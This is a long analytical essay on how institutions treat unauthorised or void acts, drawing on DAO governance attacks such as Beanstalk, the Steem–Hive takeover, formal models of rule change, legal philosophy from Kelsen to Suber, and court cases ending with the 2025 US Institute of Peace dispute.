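Redefinition works almost as well as blocking for a bid, because an invalid bid does little except take up the auctioneer's time. It is much weaker for the broker's goods, because the creditor still has to find the buyer, even though declaring the sale void may give the creditor a good claim in court. In general, declaring an act void protects people only to the extent that the harm depends on others recognising the act.

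Blocking has disadvantages too. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, points out that a hard constraint may be impossible to implement and leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as breaking the speed limit in an emergency. The alternative is enforcement, which lets people break the rule and then penalises them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats the choice between the two as an architectural decision for systems of AI agents that manage buildings. Automated checks of building rules currently examine a design document once, before construction, but agents that make decisions every day would need continuous checks on their behaviour.

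Sileno and colleagues note that computer systems generally treat permission to do something as the same thing as the power to do it, and they cite the command that grants privileges to database users. Under canon law, by contrast, a priest who leaves the priesthood keeps the sacramental powers but is forbidden to use them. To treat a former employee the same way, a database administrator would have to leave the employee's account open and rely on the employee not to use it.

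### Institutions in which whatever executes is valid

Some institutions keep their records and apply their rules in the same program. One example is a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Members usually vote with tradable tokens, and in many DAOs the program carries out a successful proposal automatically. If someone without the right key tries to move the organisation's money, the attempt fails, so nobody has to declare it void.

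Conversely, if the program carries out an act, the ledger records it as valid, even if no member intended to allow it. If we define an agent's powers as whatever the program lets the agent do, Marino and colleagues' first test can never fail, because every ability comes with a power. The members need a standard of authority from outside the program to describe an act as unauthorised.

On 17 April 2022, an attacker took the assets of Beanstalk, an organisation on the Ethereum blockchain that issued a digital currency. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), describes how the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which needs no collateral and lasts for only a single transaction. The loan gave the attacker a two-thirds majority of the votes, enough to pass a proposal and execute it immediately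 under an emergency procedure. The proposal was described as a donation to Ukraine, but it transferred Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. The attack caused about $182 million in damage, and the attacker made a profit of about $76 million.

The Beanstalk attacker had the two-thirds majority that the organisation's program required. Feichtinger and colleagues classify this as a "token control" attack, in which the attacker obtains enough votes to pass a malicious proposal through the organisation's intended voting process. Fourteen of the 28 incidents they studied involved attacks of this type. Security auditors concentrate on errors in the code, so they rarely look for these attacks. Low turnout makes the attacks easier, and an average of only about 5% of all tokens took part in votes across the organisations in the survey.

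The development team didn't accept that a valid vote had settled the matter. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022) called the event a theft of about $77 million in users' assets. The team shut off the voting system, paused the protocol and destroyed the Beanstalk currency left in the attacker's contract. These changes stopped everyone, including honest members, from passing proposals. The team couldn't reverse the transfers already made. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reported that the team offered the attacker a $1.8 million bounty for returning 90% of the money.

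### The dispute over Steem

The fight over Steem in 2020 lasted longer, and both sides used valid procedures against each other. Steem is a blockchain known mainly for the blogging site Steemit. Holders of its coins elect 20 block producers, who write the ledger, and 17 of them must approve any change to the rules. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?*, by Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, points out that producers on blockchains of this type can blacklist accounts and even reverse confirmed transactions. In November 2018, 16 of the 21 producers of a similar blockchain, EOSIO, agreed to change an account's private key to settle a dispute over who owned the account.

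Steemit Inc., the company that launched Steem, held about 20% of the coins from the beginning and had promised not to vote with them. In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the TRON blockchain, acquired the company, and he had made no such promise. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the producers then enforced the promise with a code update that stopped five accounts from transferring coins or voting. The update took away the company's ability to vote, which it had previously only promised not to use.

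The restriction lasted about a week. On 2 March, accounts Sun controlled replaced all twenty producers within an hour, and the new producers immediately lifted the restriction. Steem's voting rules help explain why the change was so complete. Each holder can support up to thirty candidates and gives each one the full weight of their coins. A group with more coins than the most popular producer's supporters can therefore win every seat.

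Much of the voting weight came from cryptocurrency exchanges. According to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex together committed more than 42 million units of voting stake, and community members accused them of using their customers' deposits. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said he had approved what he thought was a routine upgrade. Steem's software counted the coins in an account regardless of who owned them, so an exchange could vote with its customers' coins whether or not it had the authority to do so.

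The producers who imposed the restriction and those who lifted it had all won their seats under Steem's rules. The Steemit team nevertheless called the restriction "criminal and illegal", while the team's opponents called the election a hostile takeover. Changing the net had removed an ability, as Marino and colleagues' theorem requires, but the change could last only while the people who made it controlled the net. EOSIO's producers made a similar change in December 2021, when the company behind that blockchain planned to transfer its original coins to another firm. No takeover followed, which Li and colleagues attribute to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers. But the coins were only about 6% of the supply, so the two cases are not closely comparable.

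On 20 March 2020, Steem's former producers and other members of the community left to launch Hive, which copied the Steem ledger and continued it separately from block 41,818,753. Users could log in to Hive with their existing keys and find their old posts and matching balances. Sun's side still controlled Steem, and nothing on its ledger had become invalid. The people who left stopped treating that ledger as the record of who owned what, which could work only if enough others joined them. Ethereum had split in a similar way in 2016, after an attacker took about $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO. Most of Ethereum's community adopted a version of the ledger that undid the damage, while others continued the original as Ethereum Classic.

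Hive copied balances from Steem but, according to *Announcing the Launch of Hive Blockchain*, excluded Steemit's original stake and the accounts of people who had actively and publicly supported the centralisation of Steem. In *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, Steem's new producers said that Hive had taken 83.2 million coins, worth about $16.6 million, from 326 users who were entitled to them. On 20 May they responded with an update that confiscated coins from their opponents on Steem. CoinDesk's *Steem Hard Fork Confiscates $6.3M, Community Immediately Takes It Back* (2020) put the total at 23.6 million coins from 64 accounts. Soon afterwards, someone reportedly moved the coins to another exchange so that their owners could get them back. Sun denied any involvement in the confiscation.

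Each side accused the other of theft, though each ledger had processed the transfers as its program allowed. The accusations depended on ideas about ownership that neither program contained.

The founders of Hive also added a 30-day delay before newly committed coins can count in elections, to prevent another takeover. This is another example of regimentation. Under this rule, the coins that the exchanges committed on 2 March could not have counted until the beginning of April, so the community would have had time to respond. The delay would not stop a buyer prepared to wait a month.

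## Changing the rules without the power to change them

Steem's factions fought over the block producers' seats because the producers could rewrite the program, including any restriction it placed on them. Most institutions give somebody a similar power. A parliament can amend its statutes, and a club's members can vote to change its constitution. Artikis and colleagues assume that the rules stay fixed. A model that includes amendments must also specify what happens when someone tries to change a rule without the power to do so.

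### Rules that switch other rules on and off

King, Dignum and Jonker, in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (2016), treat an amendment as one more thing that an act can count as. They extend InstAL, the language in which outside events generate institutional ones, by giving every rule a name and a switch. A rule applies only while it is active. A rule-modifying event turns a named rule on or off from a certain time, which can be in the past, present or future. An amendment procedure is then a counts-as rule like any other:

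a vote by parliament to repeal rule r from time t counts as mod(deact, r, t)

The event mod(deact, r, t) deactivates rule r from time t. *Governing Governance*, King's dissertation, treats the ability to bring about such an event as a legal power over the rules, in Hohfeld's sense.

In the simplest example, Ada and Bertrand govern together. If both vote for a rule change and neither is a criminal, their vote counts as making the change. They pass a rule under which anyone found guilty of a crime becomes a criminal. Bertrand is then found guilty of a crime, and when they vote to repeal the rule, their vote has no effect. Their earlier, lawful vote had made it possible for them to lose the power to legislate.

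To handle backdated changes, the model uses states and versions. A state consists of the facts and active rules at one moment. A version is a whole timeline of states, worked out under a particular history of amendments. Ordinary events move each version from one state to the next, while a rule change moves the institution to a new version, which starts again from the original state. If a parliament votes on Wednesday for a tax that applies from Monday, the institution moves on Wednesday to a new version in which the tax rule was already active on Monday. Monday stays the same in the old version.

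### The monarch's fence law

King and colleagues illustrate retroactive repeal with a country where both a monarch and a parliament can change the law. The monarch enacts a law requiring people to paint their fences white. Parliament then repeals the monarch's power to enact laws, with effect from a date before the fence law. Under the revised law, the monarch had no power to make laws at the time, so there is no fence law and nobody has to paint their fence white.

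The formal version of the example reverses the roles and adds a step. Parliament passes the fence law, and the monarch cancels it.

| Time | Event | Current version afterwards | Does the owner have to paint the fence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parliament votes for the fence law | 1 | There is no fence yet |
| 2 | The owner builds a fence | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | The monarch repeals the fence law from time 1 | 2 | No |
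| 4 | Parliament removes the monarch's power to repeal rules from time 0 | 3 | Yes |

The monarch issues the same decree at time 3 in versions 2 and 3. It repeals the fence law in version 2 but has no effect in version 3. In version 3, the decree was valid when the monarch issued it, but parliament later made it void by retroactively removing the monarch's power to repeal rules, so that the monarch never had that power. If parliament had removed the power only from time 4, the decree would have stood, because the monarch would still have had the power at time 3.

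### Changes that depend on their own effects

An amendment procedure can also depend on what the amendment would do. The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits retroactive criminal laws. King and colleagues express this by comparing the rules before and after a change. The change counts only if it doesn't retroactively make a criminal of anyone who was innocent under the previous version.

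Their test case, based on British tax disputes, concerns UK residents who are partners in a business in Jersey. A tax rule exempts these partners from tax for an earlier year. The government votes to scrap that rule and bring back an older one that taxed them, backdating both changes to the beginning. Without the Convention's condition, both changes succeed and the partners owe tax for the earlier year. With the condition, the government succeeds in scrapping the current rule, which harms nobody, but fails to bring back the older one. This leaves the country with no tax rule, an outcome nobody voted for.

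Parliament passed a retroactive tax provision of this kind in 2008. In Britain, a statute stays in force even if a court declares it incompatible with the Convention. To match British law, a designer would have to model the Convention as prohibiting Parliament from passing such a statute without removing its power to do so.

A rule change can also remove the power used to make it. Suppose parliament votes at time 1 to repeal its power to repeal rules, with effect from time 0. If the repeal succeeded, parliament would have had no power to make it. King and colleagues resolve such cases by working out the institution's history repeatedly, each time taking account of the rule changes found in the previous round, until the history stops changing. A change is lawful only if it remains valid in the history it produces. Parliament's repeal fails this test, so parliament keeps its power to repeal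 rules.

More than one history can be stable in this way, including one in which Ada casts a valid vote and the rule never changes. The definition therefore selects histories with as many successful rule changes as possible, starting from the earliest point at which they differ. King and colleagues prove that at least one such history always exists.

### What happens to an unlawful change

King and colleagues set a requirement for the framework in their introduction: a legal rule change occurs, but an illegal one does not, and the institution "continues to operate 'as usual'".

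This is the right requirement for checking amendments. King and colleagues want software agents to help people understand the laws that apply to them, and to know when and how they can change an institution's rules. To do this, the agents need a definite answer about every vote and decree, including the confused ones. A failed amendment should also leave the other rules working. If three members of a club vote to abolish its fees at a meeting that needed ten, the treasurer has to know that the fees are still due.

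This model can't represent a successful coup as a change of rules. If a general surrounds the parliament and announces that his decrees are now law, the institution stays in its current version, because no active rule connects a general's decree to a rule-modifying event. His later decrees fail for the same reason, and his ministers' decisions fail because the ministers hold no office under the old rules. The result is the same after fifty years as after a day, even if every judge and tax collector has obeyed the general throughout. The model can record the decrees only as events in the outside world.

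The designer could add a rule that decrees from whoever controls the army count as law. The general's decree would then take effect, but only because the old constitution had authorised it. The model would represent a lawful transfer of power, and the rule would make every later coup lawful as well.

The institution's first rules raise a similar problem. In King and colleagues' framework, the designer supplies an initial state in which some rules are already active. If those rules came from a revolution, the model has to begin after it is over.

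### Suber's paradox of self-amendment

The philosopher Peter Suber came to the problem through amendments that courts and lawyers accepted even though logic seemed to rule them out. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, asks whether people can use a constitution's amendment clause to amend that same clause. Suppose a clause allows a two-thirds vote to change any rule, and a two-thirds vote replaces it with a clause that requires three-quarters. We can set this out as an argument:

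1. If two-thirds vote for a rule, the rule is valid.
2. Two-thirds have voted for a rule that amendments need three-quarters.
3. Therefore, amendments need three-quarters.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, under which two-thirds is enough. Alf Ross argued in 1969 that an amendment clause therefore can't authorise its own replacement. The usual reply is that the old clause lapses as the new one begins, so they are never in force together. Ross answered that nobody can withdraw a premise halfway through a deduction and keep the conclusion. He proposed that the authority for the change comes from an unwritten higher rule, which nobody can amend.

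Suber calls this higher rule fictitious and unnecessary. He found that 47 of the 50 American states had amended their amendment clauses, with little controversy among lawyers. In a footnote he suspected that a logic with explicit times might remove the contradiction, though nobody had yet applied one to the problem. Similarly, in King and colleagues' framework, Parliament can repeal its own power from tomorrow because it still has the power when it votes today, and only the backdated repeal fails. Suber expected that this kind of solution would not satisfy Ross, since the new clause would outlast the rule that authorised it.

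More broadly, he argues against the theory that every valid change in the law needs authorisation from an earlier, higher rule. If that were true, no legal system could begin, because its first rule would need a rule before it. A state that broke away unlawfully could also never become lawful, however long it lasted. King and colleagues' framework likewise implies that such a state could never become lawful, and it allows a legal system to begin only because the designer supplies the initial rules.

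Suber's alternative develops an idea of the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. For Hart, a country's ultimate test of what counts as law, which he called the rule of recognition, exists only because officials use it. Suber thinks acceptance can also work directly on any particular rule, and can validate what the rule of recognition "did not authorize". In *Hart's Theory of Acceptance*, a chapter of his book on the paradox, he adds that acceptance can "catch up with" an act that exceeded its authority. The act then becomes law rather than a tolerated illegality.

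If everyone, including the courts, treated Ada and Bertrand's failed repeal of the rule about criminals as valid, the rule would still be active in King and colleagues' model, but for Suber it would no longer be law. He applies the same reasoning to revolutions and to clauses that declare themselves unchangeable. A later generation can repeal such a clause if enough people accept the repeal.

The theory is much less useful for checking an amendment in advance. On the day of an unauthorised vote, nobody can know whether the amendment will turn out to be valid, because that depends on how people respond. It is also unclear whose response matters. Suber notes that Hart sometimes requires acceptance by officials, sometimes by citizens and sometimes by both.

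Hart also required acceptance to be voluntary, but after a coup people may obey because they are afraid. Suber counts resentful acquiescence under threat of violence as a pathological form of acceptance. He thinks it produces a pathological legal system in which both legality and legitimacy are compromised.

### One decree in two institutions

Jones and Sergot's notation can describe a coup without changing the old rules. The argument here is an inference from their logic, not a result that they state. Let s be a constitution and s′ the rival order that a junta proclaims. Under s, parliament (p) can impose a curfew by voting for it. Under s′, the junta (j) can impose one by decree:

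Eₚ vote ⇒ₛ Eₚ curfew

Eⱼ decree ⇒ₛ′ Eⱼ curfew

The junta decrees a curfew without a vote in parliament. Here "curfew" means that the law imposes a curfew. The four steps that closed the chair's meeting give Dₛ′ curfew, so the rival order recognises a curfew. Dₛ curfew does not follow, because no rule of s starts from an act of the junta.

We can also assume, without contradiction, that the constitution recognises the absence of a curfew, Dₛ ¬curfew. The same decree is void in s and valid in s′, which is consistent because the axiom against contradictions applies to each institution separately and no axiom connects Dₛ with Dₛ′.

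The logic doesn't determine which institution is in force. Its axioms are the same for every subscript, so swapping s and s′ throughout a valid proof leaves it valid. Which institution is in force therefore has to be added as a premise. The institutions' own rules can't supply that premise either, because if a constitution declares itself the supreme law of the country, the junta can copy that clause into its first decree.

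King and colleagues' framework allows the same comparison. In the tax example, they run one list of events through two institutions, one with the Convention's condition and one without it, and get different tax laws. One could run a general's decrees through an old constitution and a new one in the same way. The old constitution would stay unchanged while the new one went through several versions. Neither timeline would show when the country's officials switched from following the old constitution to following the new one.

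### What a fuller model would need

To represent that moment, a model would need at least:

- a record of which institution each person follows at each time;
- a threshold for how many people, and which ones, have to follow an institution before it is in force;
- a rule for inherited norms, which specifies what the new institution keeps from the old one.

The logic that Lorini and colleagues set out in *The logic of acceptance* supplies much of the record, because it already ties an institution's rules to what its members accept. *On the dynamics of institutional agreements* (2009) uses formulas of the form "if the agents in group G identify themselves with institution x, then they together accept φ". With s and s′ in place of x, such formulas could describe a colonel who accepts the curfew as a follower of the junta and a judge who rejects it as a follower of the constitution. The same paper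 adds public announcements, through which members learn that something is true within an institution, so a general's radio broadcast could be an event in the model.

Lorini and colleagues require every group of members to accept a rule. This is a kind of threshold, but it doesn't count people who have stopped acting as members. A government in exile with one loyal follower could therefore keep its whole constitution, while the junta's order also existed among its millions of followers. Determining which order governs the country would also require comparing their followings. Kelsen's test, for example, was whether people by and large obey the order. When officials switch sides is partly an empirical question.

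The third requirement is easy to overlook. In Jones and Sergot's logic, facts recognised in s do not carry over to s′. When a junta takes power, its rules therefore recognise no existing marriages or home ownership unless the designer adds a way to preserve them. One way is to add Dₛ A → Dₛ′ A for each fact A that the new order keeps. Hive's founders had to make this kind of choice when they copied most of Steem's balances but left out certain accounts.

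King and colleagues' framework covers part of the problem within a single institution, since the monarch's earlier decrees stay valid when the monarch's power is repealed, unless the repeal is backdated. Suber, borrowing a term from the legal philosopher John Finnis, calls rules "transtemporally" validated if they stay valid after the rule that authorised them is repealed. A new government that wants to keep the old marriages and property titles can treat them as transtemporally validated, or it can validate them again on its own authority, which is closer to what Kelsen called the reception of the old law.

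## What void acts still do in law

A new government that keeps the old marriages and property titles has to decide how much of the past to treat as law. Courts in settled countries face a smaller version of this problem whenever an official turns out to have acted without power. In Jones and Sergot's logic, the intruder's bang leaves nothing in the institution's record. In real legal systems, however, many defective acts are treated like valid ones because nobody notices the defect or those who notice keep quiet, as Contreras (2024) points out in *Validity and Invalidation*, a doctoral thesis in law. Even someone who objects usually can't just ignore the act. They need a ruling from a court or another competent body, and they may have only a short time to ask for one. The court may refuse to annul the act, or annul it only for the future.

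### Who decides that an act is void

The best-known argument that a void act has no legal effect from the start comes from *Marbury v Madison* (1803), in which the US Supreme Court first struck down part of a federal statute. In Contreras's reconstruction, Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that the constitution is superior to legislation, so a statute that conflicts with it is void. A void statute has no binding force, so courts must not enforce it. On this view, judges who strike down a statute only declare that it was already void. Some administrative lawyers reach the same conclusion on moral grounds, arguing that giving effect to acts beyond an official's powers would undermine the rule of law.

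Marshall's argument works once we know that the statute conflicts with the constitution, but people often disagree about whether it does. Suppose a council fines a shopkeeper under a rule that the shopkeeper thinks the council had no power to make. If each side may act on its own opinion, the council will send someone to collect the fine and the shopkeeper will refuse to let them in.

Hans Kelsen rejected the idea of a void norm. In his theory, to call a norm valid is to say that it exists, so "void norm" is a contradiction in terms. A defective statute is a valid norm until a competent body annuls it. But Kelsen also held that a norm is valid only if it was made in the way a higher norm prescribes, and the defective statute was not. To reconcile these claims, he argued that a constitution tacitly lets the legislature follow either the prescribed procedure or another of its own choosing.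 The prescribed procedure is still the preferred one, in that the constitution lets a court annul statutes made in any other way.

The tacit clause has no limits, so it would authorise the legislature to disregard every condition in the constitution. That seems a lot to concede to keep the theory consistent. Kelsen's practical advice is easier to accept. He thought that letting every citizen decide which norms to disregard would lead to near anarchy, and that courts with equal power to annul statutes might contradict one another. He therefore preferred to give the power to a single constitutional court, as Austria did in 1920.

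Kelsen's Viennese colleague Adolf Merkl had developed a more cautious theory of legal error. For Merkl, any departure from the legal conditions for an act would make it null unless the law provided otherwise. Legal systems do provide otherwise, through rules he called the *Fehlerkalkül*, or "calculation of errors", which attribute some faulty acts to the state anyway. For example, a mistaken judgment becomes final when the time to appeal runs out. Merkl could therefore distinguish the conditions for a faultless official act from the smaller set that something must meet to be an official act at all.

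The Captain of Köpenick case shows why a theory needs this minimum. Without it, every order that looks official would stand until somebody annulled it, and the mayor's arrest would have stood indefinitely because no court ever annulled it. On Merkl's approach, an order from a shoemaker in a second-hand uniform can fall below the minimum, so there is nothing to annul. Somebody still had to recognise that the order fell below it, and the commandant of Berlin did so without a hearing.

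Most countries combine the two views. According to Contreras, a few grave defects make an act void from the start in German and Spanish administrative law, and the rest make it voidable. German constitutional lawyers regard an unconstitutional statute as void from the start, Austrian lawyers as voidable, and Americans have not entirely settled the matter. These differences are smaller in practice, because courts that call an act void often make exceptions for what people have already done under it. The English legal scholar Christopher Forsyth described an unlawful administrative act as "theoretically void, yet functionally voidable".

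In some cases no competent body will annul the act. In 1962 Charles de Gaulle introduced direct elections for the French presidency through a referendum, bypassing the amendment procedure in Article 89 of the constitution. France's Constitutional Council declared that it had no jurisdiction. Almost nobody in France believes that no president since then has been lawfully elected, though that would follow if the amendment was void and stayed void.

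Contreras argues that a legal act needs both an attempt to exercise a power and a response from the community, which may recognise the attempt or withhold recognition. A community can have good reasons to recognise a defective act, such as protecting people who relied on it in good faith or avoiding a gap in the law. This explains the French amendment better than Kelsen's tacit clause, but, like Suber's theory of acceptance, it leaves open whose recognition is enough. Contreras also deliberately sets aside constitutions that begin in revolution, where people disagree most about whose recognition counts.

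### Obeying first and challenging later

In *Smith v East Elloe Rural District Council* (1956), an English landowner challenged a council's compulsory purchase of her property several years later, alleging that the council had obtained the purchase order in bad faith. The statute allowed six weeks to challenge the order in court and barred any challenge after that. By three votes to two, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the bar applied even to an order made in bad faith, although she could still sue the council's clerk for damages. Lord Radcliffe said that such an order "bears no brand of invalidity upon its forehead" and would remain as effective as a faultless one unless someone took the necessary steps to have a court quash it.

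English lawyers call this the presumption of validity, but the phrase covers two different situations. In 1973 the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche refused to comply with a government order to cut its prices, arguing that the order was invalid. The following year the House of Lords upheld an injunction that made the company comply while the dispute continued. Lord Diplock added that if the company won, the law would treat the order as never having had any effect. The presumption therefore applied to Hoffmann-La Roche only while the dispute continued, whereas the deadline in *Smith* had made it permanent for the landowner.

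In *R (Majera) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), a tribunal had released a Rwandan man on bail, but its order left out a condition that the statute required. The Home Office imposed tighter restrictions and later argued that it could do so because the tribunal's order was void. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that everyone, including the government, must obey a court's order, even an invalid one, until a court varies it or sets it aside. Otherwise, any department that disliked a ruling could look for a defect in it and ignore it without asking a judge.

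### Raising invalidity as a defence

Someone facing punishment for breaking a rule can sometimes argue that the rule is invalid, even if they never challenged it before. Lawyers call this a collateral challenge because it questions the validity of an act in proceedings about something else.

Peter Boddington smoked on a train whose operator had banned smoking in every carriage. When the British Transport Police prosecuted him, he argued that a power to regulate smoking did not include a power to ban it. A lower court held that he could not raise this argument in a criminal trial. In *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998), the House of Lords held that he could, but it rejected the argument and upheld his conviction. The judges thought it would be unfair to punish people under an invalid rule that they might have had no earlier opportunity to challenge, since a passenger may not hear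 of a smoking ban until somebody enforces it.

Whether a defendant can rely on a defect in an official act depends on what the offence requires. In *R v Wicks*, the House of Lords considered the case of a property owner who ignored a planning authority's notice to alter a building. The statute made it an offence to disobey a notice and gave owners a right of appeal against one. The judges read "notice" to mean a formally valid notice that had not been set aside, so Wicks could not argue at his trial that the authority had issued it for improper reasons.

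### How a void act can support a valid one

Forsyth turned this point into a general theory in a 1998 essay. He argued that an unlawful administrative act is void but still exists in fact, and that people who don't know the act is defective will rely on it. Whether their own acts are valid depends on their legal powers, and in particular on whether those powers require the earlier act to be valid or only to have taken place. Lawyers call this the "second actor" theory. Lord Steyn adopted it in *Boddington* as the best explanation he had seen of how an unlawful byelaw can have legal consequences.

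Suppose a town council makes a byelaw against playing music in the park, but no statute gives it power to regulate music. A constable arrests a busker under the byelaw, and the magistrates convict her. Suppose also that a statute allows constables to arrest anyone they reasonably believe to be breaking a published byelaw, while the magistrates may convict only for an offence that exists in law.

| Act | What the power to do it depends on | Result |
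|---|---|---|
| The council makes the byelaw | A statute that gives the council power over music in the park | Void, because there is no such statute |
| The constable arrests the busker | A reasonable belief that she is breaking a published byelaw | Valid, because the council did publish the byelaw and the constable had no reason to doubt it |
| The magistrates convict the busker | An offence that exists in law | Unlawful, because a void byelaw creates no offence |

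The busker can use the defect as a defence at her trial, as Boddington tried to do, but she can't sue the constable for wrongful arrest. If she doesn't know about the defect and the magistrates convict her, she owes the fine until a higher court quashes the conviction. An officer who collects the fine also acts lawfully if their power to do so depends only on the magistrates' order.

The constable's position resembles that of the constables in *Percy v Hall* (1996), who were sued by protesters they had arrested under byelaws for a military base. The Court of Appeal thought the byelaws were valid after all. It added that the constables would have had a defence even if the byelaws were invalid, provided they had reasonably believed the protesters were committing an offence.

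The formal models can represent this with very little change. In Sergot's notation, the constable's power depends on the council having *signalled* a byelaw, meaning that it tried to make one, whereas the magistrates' power depends on the attempt having succeeded. Similarly, a designer could give a caretaker the power to lock the meeting room whenever somebody bangs the mallet. An intruder's bang would still not close the meeting, but the caretaker could then lawfully lock the members out.

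One attraction of Forsyth's theory is that an act never has to be partly void. Contreras objects that people who hold that unlawful acts are void from the start can't justify their exceptions from their own premises. Forsyth has a good answer for the constable, because the power of arrest came from a different statute and never depended on the byelaw's validity. The answer is less convincing for *Smith*, where the compulsory purchase order itself did everything it was meant to do. After six weeks nobody could obtain a ruling that the order was void, so calling it void makes no difference to who has the land.

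The theory also leaves judges with much to decide. Statutes often don't specify whether an official's power depends on a valid earlier act or only on an apparent one. A court then has to decide whether the official, the public or the person the official acted against should bear the consequences of the mistake.

### Officers with a faulty title

Sometimes the defect is in the officer's appointment and not in anything the officer did. If a registrar's appointment turns out to be invalid, a strict counts-as rule would make every marriage the registrar performed void too. To avoid results like this, courts in the common-law countries developed the de facto officer doctrine. It treats the acts of someone with a faulty title as valid for the public, if three conditions hold:

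- the office legally exists;
- the person actually occupies it and performs its duties;
- the person has "colour of title", which usually means an apparent appointment or election, although a long enough reputation as the officer can be sufficient.

The Connecticut Supreme Court's *State v Carroll* (1871) is the classic American statement of the de facto officer doctrine. The doctrine covers an officer who forgot to take an oath, one who was not eligible for the post, and one whose appointing body lacked the power to appoint, as long as the public did not know of the defect.

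Courts give two main reasons for the de facto officer doctrine. People who deal with an official can't be expected to investigate the appointment, so they should not suffer if it proves defective. Government would also become very difficult if anyone who lost a case or received a tax bill could challenge the appointment of the judge or tax collector. The doctrine validates the officer's acts but does not cure the defect in the officer's title, so the state can still bring proceedings to remove the officer.

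An officer's own knowledge can affect whether his acts are valid. In the English case *Coppard v HM Customs & Excise* (2003), a judge had heard a High Court case without the necessary authorisation. The Court of Appeal upheld his judgment because he and everyone else had believed he was authorised. It added that the de facto officer doctrine could not help someone who knew he was not a judge of that court, even if the public believed he was. Voigt would have failed this test, and he also had no appointment to Köpenick's city hall, not even a defective one.

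A prompt objection can also defeat the doctrine. In *Ryder v United States* (1995), a member of the Coast Guard challenged the appointment of the military appeal judges while they were still hearing his case. The appointments proved invalid, and the US Supreme Court gave him a new hearing before a properly appointed panel. The court reasoned that using the doctrine to protect the earlier decision would leave people little incentive to raise such objections.

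*Norton v Shelby County* (1886) set a stricter limit. In 1867 Tennessee's legislature had replaced the justices of the peace who governed the county around Memphis with a board of commissioners. The commissioners issued bonds to buy shares in a railway. The state's highest court then held that the statute creating the board was unconstitutional. Norton, who owned some of the bonds, argued that the county had to pay him because the commissioners had at least been de facto officers.

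The US Supreme Court rejected Norton's claim. Justice Stephen Field accepted the de facto officer doctrine and the reasons for it, but he held that nobody can be a de facto officer of an office that does not exist. An unconstitutional statute creates no office, he wrote, and is "as inoperative as though it had never been passed". He read *State v Carroll* as covering only unconstitutional appointments to offices that exist. Norton also argued that the county had later ratified the bonds. Field answered that only a body with the power to issue the bonds could ratify them, and by then a new state constitution required a popular vote.

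Norton had relied on the commissioners as much as a couple relies on a registrar, so the usual reasons for the doctrine applied to him. The rule about offices serves a different purpose, which is to stop a legislature from creating a body that the constitution forbids and keeping the results by working quickly.

Some acts can be valid even when an entire government lacked authority. During the American Civil War, the secessionist government of Texas sold US bonds belonging to the state to pay for supplies. After the war Texas sued to recover them. In *Texas v White* (1869), the US Supreme Court held that secession had been null, so Texas had never left the Union. But it also held that the secessionist legislature's ordinary acts were generally valid, such as laws protecting marriage, regulating inheritance and governing the transfer of property, because people needed them for peace and good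 order. Acts in support of the rebellion were void, including the bond sale, so Texas won.

*Texas v White* sorts acts by their purpose, while the de facto officer doctrine sorts them by who performed them and how that person came to hold office. Courts in other countries later adapted the doctrine when they had to judge whole regimes.

Even a lawful legislature can enact invalid statutes on a large scale. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada held that almost a century of Manitoba's statutes were invalid because the province had enacted them only in English, although its constitution required French as well. Treating them all as void would have left the province with hardly any statutes and put the composition of its legislature in doubt. The judges noted that the de facto officer doctrine would save many past transactions but could not supply laws for the future. They therefore gave the invalid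 statutes legal force until the province could translate and re-enact them.

### The takeover of the US Institute of Peace

In a recent American dispute, new leaders took physical control of the United States Institute of Peace, a court declared their acts void, and an appeal court suspended that declaration. The D.C. Circuit's *United States Institute of Peace v. Kenneth Jackson* (2025) sets out the background. Congress created the Institute in 1984 as an independent, nonprofit body to promote the peaceful resolution of conflicts. Three of the fifteen seats on its board go to the secretary of state, the secretary of defense and the president of the National Defense University. The US president appoints the other twelve members with the Senate's consent, and the statute restricts the grounds for removing them.

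On 19 February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order requiring the Institute to reduce its work and staff to the legal minimum. On 14 March he dismissed the appointed board members without relying on any of the statutory grounds. The three remaining members replaced the Institute's president, George Moose, with Kenneth Jackson, an official at the US Agency for International Development.

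Moose's staff still held the building. On 14 March they turned away a team from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, but the team got in three days later with a police escort. *U.S. Institute of Peace v. Kenneth Jackson* (2025), an America First Policy Institute commentary that sides with the administration, also mentions this entry under escort. Moose's staff had called the police to report intruders. The officers had to decide on the spot who was in charge, and the police department later said that Jackson had shown them documents naming him acting president. The officers made Moose leave. Langerhans had asked Voigt for such a document but never received one. The validity of Jackson's documents depended on whether the president could lawfully dismiss the board.

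The new leadership dismissed most of the staff and transferred the headquarters to the General Services Administration, which manages federal property. Five of the dismissed board members sued. They argued that their removals broke the statute, that they were therefore still members, and that everything done in the Institute's name under the new leadership was invalid. The government replied that the Institute exercised executive power and that Article II of the Constitution requires that the president be able to dismiss people who exercise such power, so the statute's restrictions on removal were unconstitutional.

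The board members therefore alleged that the new leadership's acts were void, while the government alleged that the part of the statute protecting the board was void.

On 19 May 2025 Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the board members. JURIST's *US federal judge rules Trump lacks authority to dismantle US Institute* (2025) reports that she found a breach of the removal provision and called the president's actions a "gross usurpation of power". She accepted that the Institute was part of the federal government for constitutional purposes, but not that it exercised the kind of executive power that would make the removal restrictions unconstitutional. The people who had run the Institute since March therefore lacked authority, and she declared their acts "null and void". Her injunction reinstated the board members and reversed various acts by the new leadership.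 Moose and his colleagues returned to the building that week.

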